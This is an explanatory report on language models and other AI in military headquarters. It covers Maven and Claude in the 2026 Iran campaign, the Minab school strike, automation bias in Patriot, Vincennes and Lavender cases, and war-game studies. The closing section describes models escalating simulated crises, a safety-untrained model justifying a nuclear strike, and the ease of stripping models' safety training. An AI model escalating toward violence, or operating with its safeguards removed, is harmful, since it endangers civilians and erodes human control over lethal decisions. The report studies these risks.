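The control channel is the most valuable thing for an enemy to capture, because it reaches every drone. The Northrop Grumman team kept a separate emergency channel that could make all its aircraft land at once. A real swarm needs something similar in case its software goes wrong, but an enemy who could forge that signal would bring down the whole swarm. Forged attack orders would be worse, because they could kill people. A sensible design would therefore make "stop" easy to send and require much stronger proof of the sender's identity before accepting a new target.

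## General AI models in headquarters: exercises and the 2026 Iran campaign

A missile or a swarm of drones normally gets its targets from a headquarters. The commander's staff there gathers reports about the enemy, drafts plans, arranges fuel and ammunition, and turns the commander's decisions into orders. Most staff work consists of reading, comparing and writing, so it suits language models much better than steering a drone does.

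Much of this use is ordinary office work. According to CDO Magazine, more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used the department's GenAI.mil platform within five months and deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents. Agents are models that carry out a task in several steps and use other software to do it. Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reported that Google's agents would start with routine jobs on unclassified networks.

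Other tasks are closer to combat. Suppose a staff wants to stop an enemy brigade from crossing a river. A model can summarise 60 reports about the brigade and propose its fuel depot as a target. It can then match the depot with a missile that has enough range, draft a few plans for the attack and work out how much fuel the escorting aircraft need. A mistake in the summary can affect all the later steps.

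### How Maven combines data and models

The US military does much of this work in the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The system merges more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times.

The data come from sources such as satellites, radars and people. Narrow models handle the images. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes computer vision software that can compare satellite pictures in fine detail to look for changes. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude scans documents and summarises the relevant ones. Maven can then suggest targets, help rank them, and show which munitions and how much fuel an attack would need. Staff arrange the strike by clicking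 and dragging items on a screen.

Before this stage, intelligence analysts and imagery specialists supply much of the information about a site. After Maven has helped produce a list of proposed targets, the list goes through further review, traditionally by people including lawyers and operational commanders, before a crew launches the weapon. As long as those reviewers really can reject a target, Maven is decision support and does not have direct control.

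Staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg. Some of the lost hours were probably useful, because an officer who works through a list by hand has more chances to notice an odd entry.

### Machine-written plans against human ones

The best public comparison of human staff and software comes from a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams build a tool for one part of battle management, usually within two weeks, and military crews try it on simulated problems. The first experiment took place in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.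 The Air Force said AI made planning in that experiment seven times faster without adding mistakes.

In DASH-2, seven teams wrote software to choose the best available weapon for a given target. The tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, a general on the project said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The tools were therefore about 400 times as fast per plan. But some of their plans would not have worked, for subtle reasons such as a sensor that did not suit the weather.

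The official account is more favourable. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley says the software was as accurate as the human crews. In one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be true, because human crews also write plans that don't work.

Speed helps less than these figures suggest, because somebody has to check the plans. The software wrote ten plans in eight seconds, but an officer who spent two minutes checking each would need 20 minutes, longer than the human staff took to write three. The officer could stop at the first sound plan, but would need enough experience to spot a subtle fault. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be wrong, and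 no staff could read all 6,000.

The most impressive result came from DASH-3 in September 2025. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain typically took about 19 minutes to generate plans, and evaluators judged 48% of those plans workable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were judged workable.

This comparison favours the software, as Colonel John Ohlund, the project's director, largely acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The Air Force compared the best tool with the human crews as a whole. Most participants knew air operations, but they had one hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company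 behind the best tool had converted all the spreadsheets and written guidance into a form its algorithm could use. Experienced planners working on familiar problems would probably have done much better than 48%.

One advantage of the software should carry over to real headquarters. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered what they had read about missiles and jammers, but the best tools did not. A program would be useful even if it only reminded planners of the right figures.

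Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand. This gap matters because the general's example of a faulty plan in DASH-2 involved the weather. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. One participant described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions", useful starting points that still needed work. The Air Force did not name the companies or say which tools used language models, so DASH is better evidence about planning software as a whole than about general AI models.

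Drafting possible plans is only one of 13 steps the Air Force uses to produce a plan that forces can carry out. In May 2026, a successor called MASH combined three steps, using tools from different companies to identify objects in incoming data, match them with weapons or other means, and draft plans. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, one captain said that a tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the software they finished five or six in that time. The Air Force was still analysing the data and gave no accuracy figures.

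Accuracy matters more when one tool passes its results to the next. If each tool is right 97% of the time and nobody corrects errors in between, the final result is right about 91% of the time with three tools and about 67% with 13.

Another DASH event ended in September 2026, with a Space Force officer leading a mixed crew. According to *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026), the Air Force designed the process so that successful tools can move to classified networks for operational use. The published results again omitted the share of workable plans.

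| Experiment | Human staff | With AI tools | Published quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | No time given | Seven times as fast | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2, 2025 | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in 8 seconds | On a par with people, some subtle errors |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% workable for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | One tasking in 50–60 minutes | Five or six in the same time | None |

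### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used such tools on a large scale in its war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, reported hitting 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). By 11 March the total had passed 5,500.

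A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't mean staff chose them at that rate. Centcom keeps a target list that the United States has compiled over decades, and it had had the most time to prepare the first day's targets. The figure also doesn't measure how much AI contributed. Centcom's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, called the effort nearly double the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" assault on Iraq, so a force without language models had managed about half as much. The supply of aircraft and missiles also limits how many targets a force can hit.

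The Washington Post, citing people familiar with the system, reported that Claude was part of Maven and in daily use across most of the military, according to *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News International, 2026). The Decoder's summary of the Post report says the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Passages from the same report on the link page skybrian-links say the AI tools also evaluated strikes afterwards. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal listed intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battle scenarios among Claude's uses. Hours before the strikes, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic, but replacing it would take months.

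It is unclear which part of Maven suggested the targets. The Post's sources described Maven and Claude together, while Albergotti's sources attributed the suggestions to Maven and said Claude had the narrower job of scanning and summarising documents. Even if Claude only summarised reports, what it included or left out could have affected the choice of targets. If it proposed targets, it was doing part of the work of command, though people still had to approve them. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials credited Maven as a whole with identifying top-priority targets and helping to choose weapons.

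None of these accounts describes direct control. Cooper said in a video on 11 March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. He also said that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days. Both statements can be true, but if the other steps take seconds, the human decision is the slowest step and the obvious one for a hurried headquarters to shorten.

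### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Bloomberg investigation. An earlier Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV, estimated that 120 children had died.

The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite pictures show that by 2017 builders had added walls and entrances separating it from the base, and a picture from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

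Early reports blamed people. Human Rights Watch, citing the New York Times, says that Centcom officers created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Washington Post reporting carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also described a probable intelligence error on the target list. According to Futurism, officials told the Times that the cause was ultimately human error, but investigators were still examining whether AI models or other data programs were to blame.

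A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the mistake on the people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photographs for target lists. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made it, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible for a program instructed to run such a search, but Maven was already in use and the school stayed on the list.

In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation gave Bloomberg a fuller account. The site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, went into Maven with other potential targets and was among the targets recommended for the first day. Some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and, for reasons that are unclear, expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding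 faults in it, and there was no evidence that its software was to blame.

AI's documented role is therefore limited. A wrong entry passed through a system that contains AI, and anonymous officials said some staff trusted that system to catch errors. None of these accounts says that Claude or any other language model proposed the school as a target or summarised or checked its file. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, also citing the New York Times, notes that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered functions.

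The officials described other causes too. The administration had demanded an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to settle the targets. The Pentagon had cut Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site, though it is uncertain whether a review would have caught the error. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the American failure to update the database and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence" and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

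A faster headquarters makes old errors in its files more dangerous. If one entry in 500 is out of date, a list of 1,000 targets will contain two on average. A staff that worked through only 100 targets a day might have found one of them before the strike. In Minab, a general model with direct control would have started with the same wrong entry and had no human reviewers to check its work, although the human reviewers there didn't stop the attack either.

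### The Pentagon's network of agents

In June 2026, less than four months after the strike, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. MeriTalk reports that the agents are also supposed to recommend courses of action and speed up tasks that people now coordinate by hand. The system builds on Palantir's work for Maven and on software from a newer company, Lumbra, that coordinates the agents. According to Soldier Systems Daily (2026), the office in charge is working with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America, and became the Super Intelligence Office in November.

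The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision, and it promises rigorous testing and oversight. By that description, the network is decision support, although the military's revised targeting doctrine allows for future AI systems that initiate actions.

A commander can choose only among the options that AI agents present. Suppose the agents read 10,000 reports overnight and present three possible attacks in the morning. The commander decides which attack to order, if any, but the agents have already selected which reports to use and which options to leave out. Human staffs filter information too, but a commander can ask an officer why a fourth option is missing and usually knows that officer's strengths and habits. An agent can also give a reason, but it may not be what actually shaped the agent's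 choice. A practical safeguard would be to record rejected options and have a separate group of officers review a sample.

### Which mistakes a staff can catch

A general model is fairly safe for a task if, before anything irreversible happens, a person can check the result against information the model did not use. A recent satellite picture would have helped in the Minab case, but rereading the file would not have, because the file itself was wrong.

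| Task | A workable check | If nobody catches the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating fuel and supplies | Recalculate with ordinary software | Aircraft turn back or units run short |
| Matching a weapon to a target | Compare range, warhead and weather with reference data | The weapon misses or does more damage than planned |
| Summarising reports | Open the originals | The staff plans on false information |
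| Drafting a plan | Experienced planners and a simulation | The attack may fail and cost lives |
| Flagging doubtful target files | An analyst looks at the site again | A wrong entry stays on the list |
| Proposing a target | Recent images and sources outside the database | The force may kill civilians |

An officer can quickly confirm that a sentence quoted in a model's summary is in the original report, but has to read the whole report to find what the model left out. An omission hardly matters in a routine supply update, but a summary of a report on a target could leave out the sentence that mentions a school.

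Flagging doubtful files is probably the most attractive use of general models in targeting, because wrongly flagging a real military base takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing files with public sources such as Google Maps, according to the report on NDTV. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. The danger is that staff will assume somebody has checked any file without a warning, which is close to what officials say happened at Centcom. Such software should only be able to hold a target back for review, and the lack of a warning should never count as approval.

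Commanders cannot check a choice about what a campaign should achieve the way they can check a fuel calculation. A model can usefully list arguments for and against attacking a country's navy first to make its government negotiate, but a good record at calculating fuel is not a good reason to accept its recommendation.

### What outsiders can't judge

The Soufan Center (2026) noted that the details of how the US military used Claude in planning were not public in early March, and later reporting has revealed only some of them. The public still doesn't know how many targets a language model proposed, how often officers rejected them or how many were wrong. Models from other companies are now also cleared for classified networks, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Results for Claude might therefore not apply to the models the staff uses next.

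The Minab investigation could answer some of these questions. Officials said in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, people familiar with the matter said senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Without the report, the public account depends on anonymous sources, some of whom may have reasons to blame either the software or the data. Palantir also employs several former senior military officials, some with high-level security clearances at Centcom's headquarters.

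Secrecy also limits the exercises. DASH-3 used unclassified approximations of real weapons data because getting new software approved for classified networks could have taken months. A tool might do better or worse with the real data, and outsiders are unlikely to see the results.

Even the rejection rate would be hard to interpret. If officers rejected two of 800 proposed targets, the proposals may have been excellent, or the officers may have been approving nearly everything regardless of quality. A headquarters could test this by adding known errors to the list during an exercise and counting how many the officers catch.

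## Accidents and experiments on human approval

Officers who approve nearly every target a machine proposes may be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations without enough checking. Governments and companies usually respond to fears about AI in war by promising that a person will approve each attack. If that person would approve almost anything, the AI system effectively has direct control.

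Little public evidence exists yet on how well officers check the output of language models. But air defence crews have worked with automatic recommendations for decades, and investigators have documented some of the crews' worst mistakes in detail.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, reports that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, which was designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

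On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radar missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they shot down the jet, killing both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists many causes. The computer's criteria covered radar-homing missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly, had probably lost power without any warning to the crew. The battery lacked one set of IFF codes, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew couldn't see the wider air picture. The battery's crew followed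 their rules, but if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

Commanders then tried to add a human check by leaving batteries in automatic mode but keeping the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. In automatic mode, a ready launcher fires at once, and the first available one did. There was no ballistic missile, so the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

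The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It also reported 41,000 friendly sorties and nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Patriot fired at 11 targets in all, and two of them were friendly aircraft. That is about one mistake per 20,000 friendly sorties, but nearly one in five of the targets Patriot fired at. When real threats are this rare, even a very low error rate can make an alarm unreliable.

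In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew's approval added very little, because they had only the computer's label, a missing IFF reply and a minute to think. In the second case, a person gave the decisive order without realising what it would do. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper, and one of the later investigators said it had predicted everything that happened.

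Neither shootdown is good evidence against automation itself. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles, eight with clear success and one with probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage. A crew working by hand could hardly have done this in the time available.

### The Vincennes and Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing about 290 people.

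The ship's Aegis radar and weapons system had tracked the airliner correctly. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), the recorded data show a steady climb inside the assigned air corridor. But early in the flight, an operator picked up a military identification signal, possibly from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas. The operator had pointed the equipment at the airport, and it did not follow the airliner automatically. The operator announced that the plane was an F-14 fighter, and almost everyone in the control room accepted this.

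The captain had less than a minute to make the final decision. In the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, another sailor began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although that sailor's own console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats also had the altitude on a console, but relied on the increasingly loud reports and never checked it. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who expect an attack reject information that doesn't fit.

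Senior commanders disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that the last false report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had settled the matter, because the aircraft was still approaching and not answering warnings.

The crew could misread correct data, and one officer never looked at the right number on a console. But a fully automatic Aegis might still have shot down the airliner. Aegis measured the aircraft's position, height and speed, but Crowe pointed out that nobody had claimed it could identify the type. A program written to fire at any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings would also have fired.

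In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg mistakenly fired at two US F/A-18s in the Red Sea. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's data link and IFF had been failing for weeks, but the ship's crew wrongly believed that both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. After the missile launches, someone radioed "Stop shooting at us," but the officer in charge of the strike group's watch took almost five minutes to act, and a human veto is of little use if it takes longer than the missile's flight.

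### Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre of Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system, on 26 September 1983, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. The computer signalled that American missiles were on their way. Petrov judged the warning to be a false alarm and reported it as one. RFE/RL reports that a satellite had registered sunlight on cloud tops as a launch, and that the program for filtering out such reflections had failed.

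Petrov spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut", but there were also good reasons to doubt the alarm. The system reported only five missiles, far fewer than Petrov expected in a real first strike, and ground radar did not confirm them. The odds also favoured a false alarm. If a new warning system raises one false alarm a year and a surprise attack comes once in 1,000 years, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Even in a period so tense that an attack comes once in a century, only about one alarm in 100 is real.

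The popular claim that one man's intuition prevented a nuclear war goes further than the evidence. Petrov's job was to report an attack, and others would have decided how to respond. A text on RallyPoint, copied from Wikipedia, says that Russia's mission to the United Nations later stated that retaliation required several sources to confirm an attack. Petrov's superiors might have waited for that confirmation, although they would have had only minutes to decide and a report from an officer they trusted.

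People also remember Petrov because the warning was false. An officer who dismissed a genuine warning for the same reasons would have made a terrible mistake. The case is decent evidence for giving people a second source of information and letting them disagree with a machine, but it doesn't show how often human intuition is right.

### Nine thousand people and a silhouette

Unlike accident reports, experiments can measure how often people follow bad advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person saw ten partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds each. In most rounds, they then received advice from what they believed was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers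 randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, people with moderate prior knowledge of AI changed their answers most often.

| Measure of AI background | Switched at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
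| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Practical experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The other effects were smaller. When the advice came from an AI, participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, and 1.7 points more often when the algorithm was described as thoroughly tested.

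Switching was sometimes the right choice, since some of the advice was correct. The average person got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who does that poorly has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people's experience with AI, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the curve.

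*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets did the same task in May 2025. In easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0–21.3%), after adjustment for differences such as sex and practice scores. Cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested AI adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

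This is encouraging, and training is a plausible reason. But the cadets were volunteers, they did far better in practice (77% correct against 52%), and the public had answered in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably a misleading measure of distrust because, from the trial counts, it seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

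Both experiments may well understate the problem in a headquarters. Participants committed themselves to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a target list usually sees the machine's choice first. Participants could also check three features of an aircraft against a guide, but an officer often can't check a language model's fluent summary without opening other files. People also tend to relax when a machine is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more such errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People could therefore find a better model's remaining mistakes harder to catch.

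### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known allegations of automatic approval in war concern Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that Israel's military was using an AI-based system called Lavender to identify people for assassination, according to Fortune (2024). GZERO Media's *Israel’s lethal AI* summarises the main claims from anonymous intelligence officials, who said that Lavender had marked 37,000 potential targets and that the military used it despite knowing that about 10% of its identifications were wrong.

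+972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* reports that officers admit to spending 20 seconds on approving a strike. Common Dreams, quoting the original investigation, reports that officers briefly checked that the target was male before bombing a house. If so, the check was nearly useless, because it would catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a man with a similar name or a phone that used to belong to someone else.

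The Israeli military disputes this account. It said its information systems are "merely tools for analysts", who must independently examine each target and verify that an attack is lawful (The Washington Times, 2024). It also rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people (Opinio Juris, *Expedient or Reckless*, 2024). Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

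The military's reply doesn't refute the sources, because officers could have skipped the examination even if they had orders to examine every target. But a few anonymous officers can't establish how thousands of checks went. Logs of how long each review took, which files the analyst opened and how many names the analyst rejected would help settle the question, but the military has not published any. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that if the reviews were as hurried as reported, it was probably because of a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and tired analysts.

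An army that wanted longer reviews could have staffed them. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. At half an hour each, which may still be too little for a decision to kill someone, it takes 18,500 hours, or roughly a month's work for 100 analysts.

### A thousand targets a day

The same arithmetic applies to any fast campaign. The United States reported attacking 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours in Iran. One team reviewing all of them as they came in would have about 86 seconds per target. Twenty teams on duty around the clock would have about 29 minutes per target, but staffing them in eight-hour shifts would take 60 teams. A force can review targets weeks in advance, but it then has to check that nothing has changed.

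Suppose 10% of the 1,000 nominations are wrong and the reviewers catch half of these 100 errors. Fifty wrong targets remain. If the reviewers approve all 900 correct nominations, about one approved target in 19 is wrong. The table shows the number of errors left under other assumptions.

| Share of 1,000 nominations that are wrong | No review | Reviewers catch half | Reviewers catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
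| 1% | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 20 |

Good nominations with no review leave ten errors, the same number as poor nominations with excellent review. Armies therefore can't treat human approval as a substitute for accurate software and up-to-date files.

A second reviewer helps only if they don make the same mistakes as the first. If each independently catches half of 100 errors, 25 get past both. But if both read the same outdated file, the second will miss nearly all of the 50 errors the first missed.

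Reviewers find it hard to stay suspicious when errors are rare. If 1% of nominations are wrong and each review takes 29 minutes, a team meets one wrong target in about 48 hours of work, or six shifts. After the Patriot shootdowns, the general in charge of Army air defence training asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley largely answered that nobody should expect crews to do this.

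### What a reviewer needs

Time is the most obvious requirement, and a commander can measure it. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to open the original reports and compare recent images, a system that delivers a target every two minutes needs at least five reviewers, or it should produce fewer targets. If a weapon has to fire within seconds, people can control it only beforehand, by deciding when to switch it on and what it may shoot at.

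Reviewers also need information that didn't come from the machine. A Patriot crew with a working link to other radars might have recognised the Tornado. On the Vincennes, the altitude was available, but the officer who needed it got a colleague's shouted report instead. Analysts could write down their own judgement before seeing a model's recommendation, as participants did in the experiments. This takes longer, but it prevents the recommendation from shaping what they look for. A 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the output themselves.

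Reviewers must also be free in practice to refuse an attack. Petrov's superiors promised him a reward, according to RFE/RL, but later reprimanded him over paperwork, and the false alarm embarrassed senior officers. An analyst who sees that happen to a colleague may approve the next doubtful target. A commander who counts approved targets per shift discourages refusals even without forbidding them. It helps if the system attacks only after a person approves, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, because a tired or distracted reviewer who does nothing then causes a delay instead of a strike.

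Finally, reviewers need to know how often the system is wrong, and under which conditions. An overall accuracy of 95% is of limited use to someone reviewing a building if the software is right about tanks 99% of the time and about buildings 70% of the time. The Defense Science Board noted that one IFF mode had performed very poorly in many training exercises before 2003, but nobody had fixed it. A general model's error rate may also change with a software update or a differently worded request, so relying on an old figure can be worse than having none.

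Training can make these conditions more effective, but it doesn't replace them. After 2003, the Army changed Patriot training to teach crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

### The case for trusting the machine

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that people make terrible decisions under stress, and that the accidents above include several. Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes as an example of people rejecting a machine's correct output, the opposite of automation bias. They write that the crew rejected Aegis's identification of the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The official investigation contradicts them on the identification, but their broader point holds for the altitude, which the crew got wrong even though Aegis had it right.

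A very simple program could have helped. Crowe recommended a display showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and software could also have warned the captain when a sailor's report contradicted the radar. The captain would still have decided whether to fire.

Too much human control can also lead to deaths. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley, who is generally sceptical of automation, writes that this in effect removed Patriot from combat, because there is often no time to request approval when a ballistic missile is coming. By luck, there were no more missiles to intercept. Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against a large salvo, which would overwhelm people trying to approve each shot.

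A force can also require a person and a program to agree before it attacks. Suppose each wrongly judges 10% of harmless objects to be threats, and their errors are independent. Together they would wrongly attack only 1%. But if each also misses 10% of real threats, the two together would let 19% through. Officers planning tomorrow's strikes can accept that because they can look again at a target they rejected, but the same rule would be dangerous on a ship under missile attack, where the crew has no time to reconsider.

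## Simulated crises with language models in command

An officer who checks proposed targets is working in a war that someone else decided to fight. A general-purpose model in command would also have to decide whether to answer a border raid with a protest or an air strike, how far to go if the enemy hits back, and in the worst case whether to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a model that drafts the options can still influence it.

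There is no public record of a language model commanding forces in a real crisis, so researchers put models into war games. A war game gives each player a country, a situation and a set of possible actions. The organisers, or a program, then work out what happens, and the players choose their next move.

### Eight countries for fourteen days

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. A separate model described the consequences to every country before its next turn. The prompts told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation.

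The researchers ran ten simulations per model from each of three starting points: a cyberattack, an invasion and a neutral situation with no attack. The table shows the results from the neutral situation. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

| Model | Violent non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Nuclear actions per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
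| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.6% | 0.20% | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.21% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 20.4 |

GPT-3.5 ordered more than one nuclear strike per simulation on average. Nuclear strikes made up only 0.21% of its actions, but the eight countries together took several hundred actions over the two simulated weeks.

Rivera and colleagues also scored each action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, with posturing at 4 and violence at 28. By this measure, all five models escalated early, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. In some runs the score rose by more than 50% in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted these jumps. All the models also built up their armed forces, although they had the option to disarm, which brought benefits such as political stability.

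GPT-4-Base, a model without safety training, once justified a simulated nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Companies don't offer such models as advisers, but Rivera and colleagues point out that safety training is fairly easy to remove. An army might do this if it found a model's refusals inconvenient.

The study was a proof of concept, as Rivera and colleagues acknowledge in its limitations section. Some of the fictional countries wanted to change the world order and others wanted to preserve it, so even the neutral scenario had a potential source of conflict. Rivera and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have learned from international relations literature that focuses more on how wars start than on how they stop.

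*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) added a human comparison by giving models and people the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The published version compares the models with 214 national security experts. In an early version, models and experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions, and the size of the difference varied by model. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, though the game had no nuclear options.

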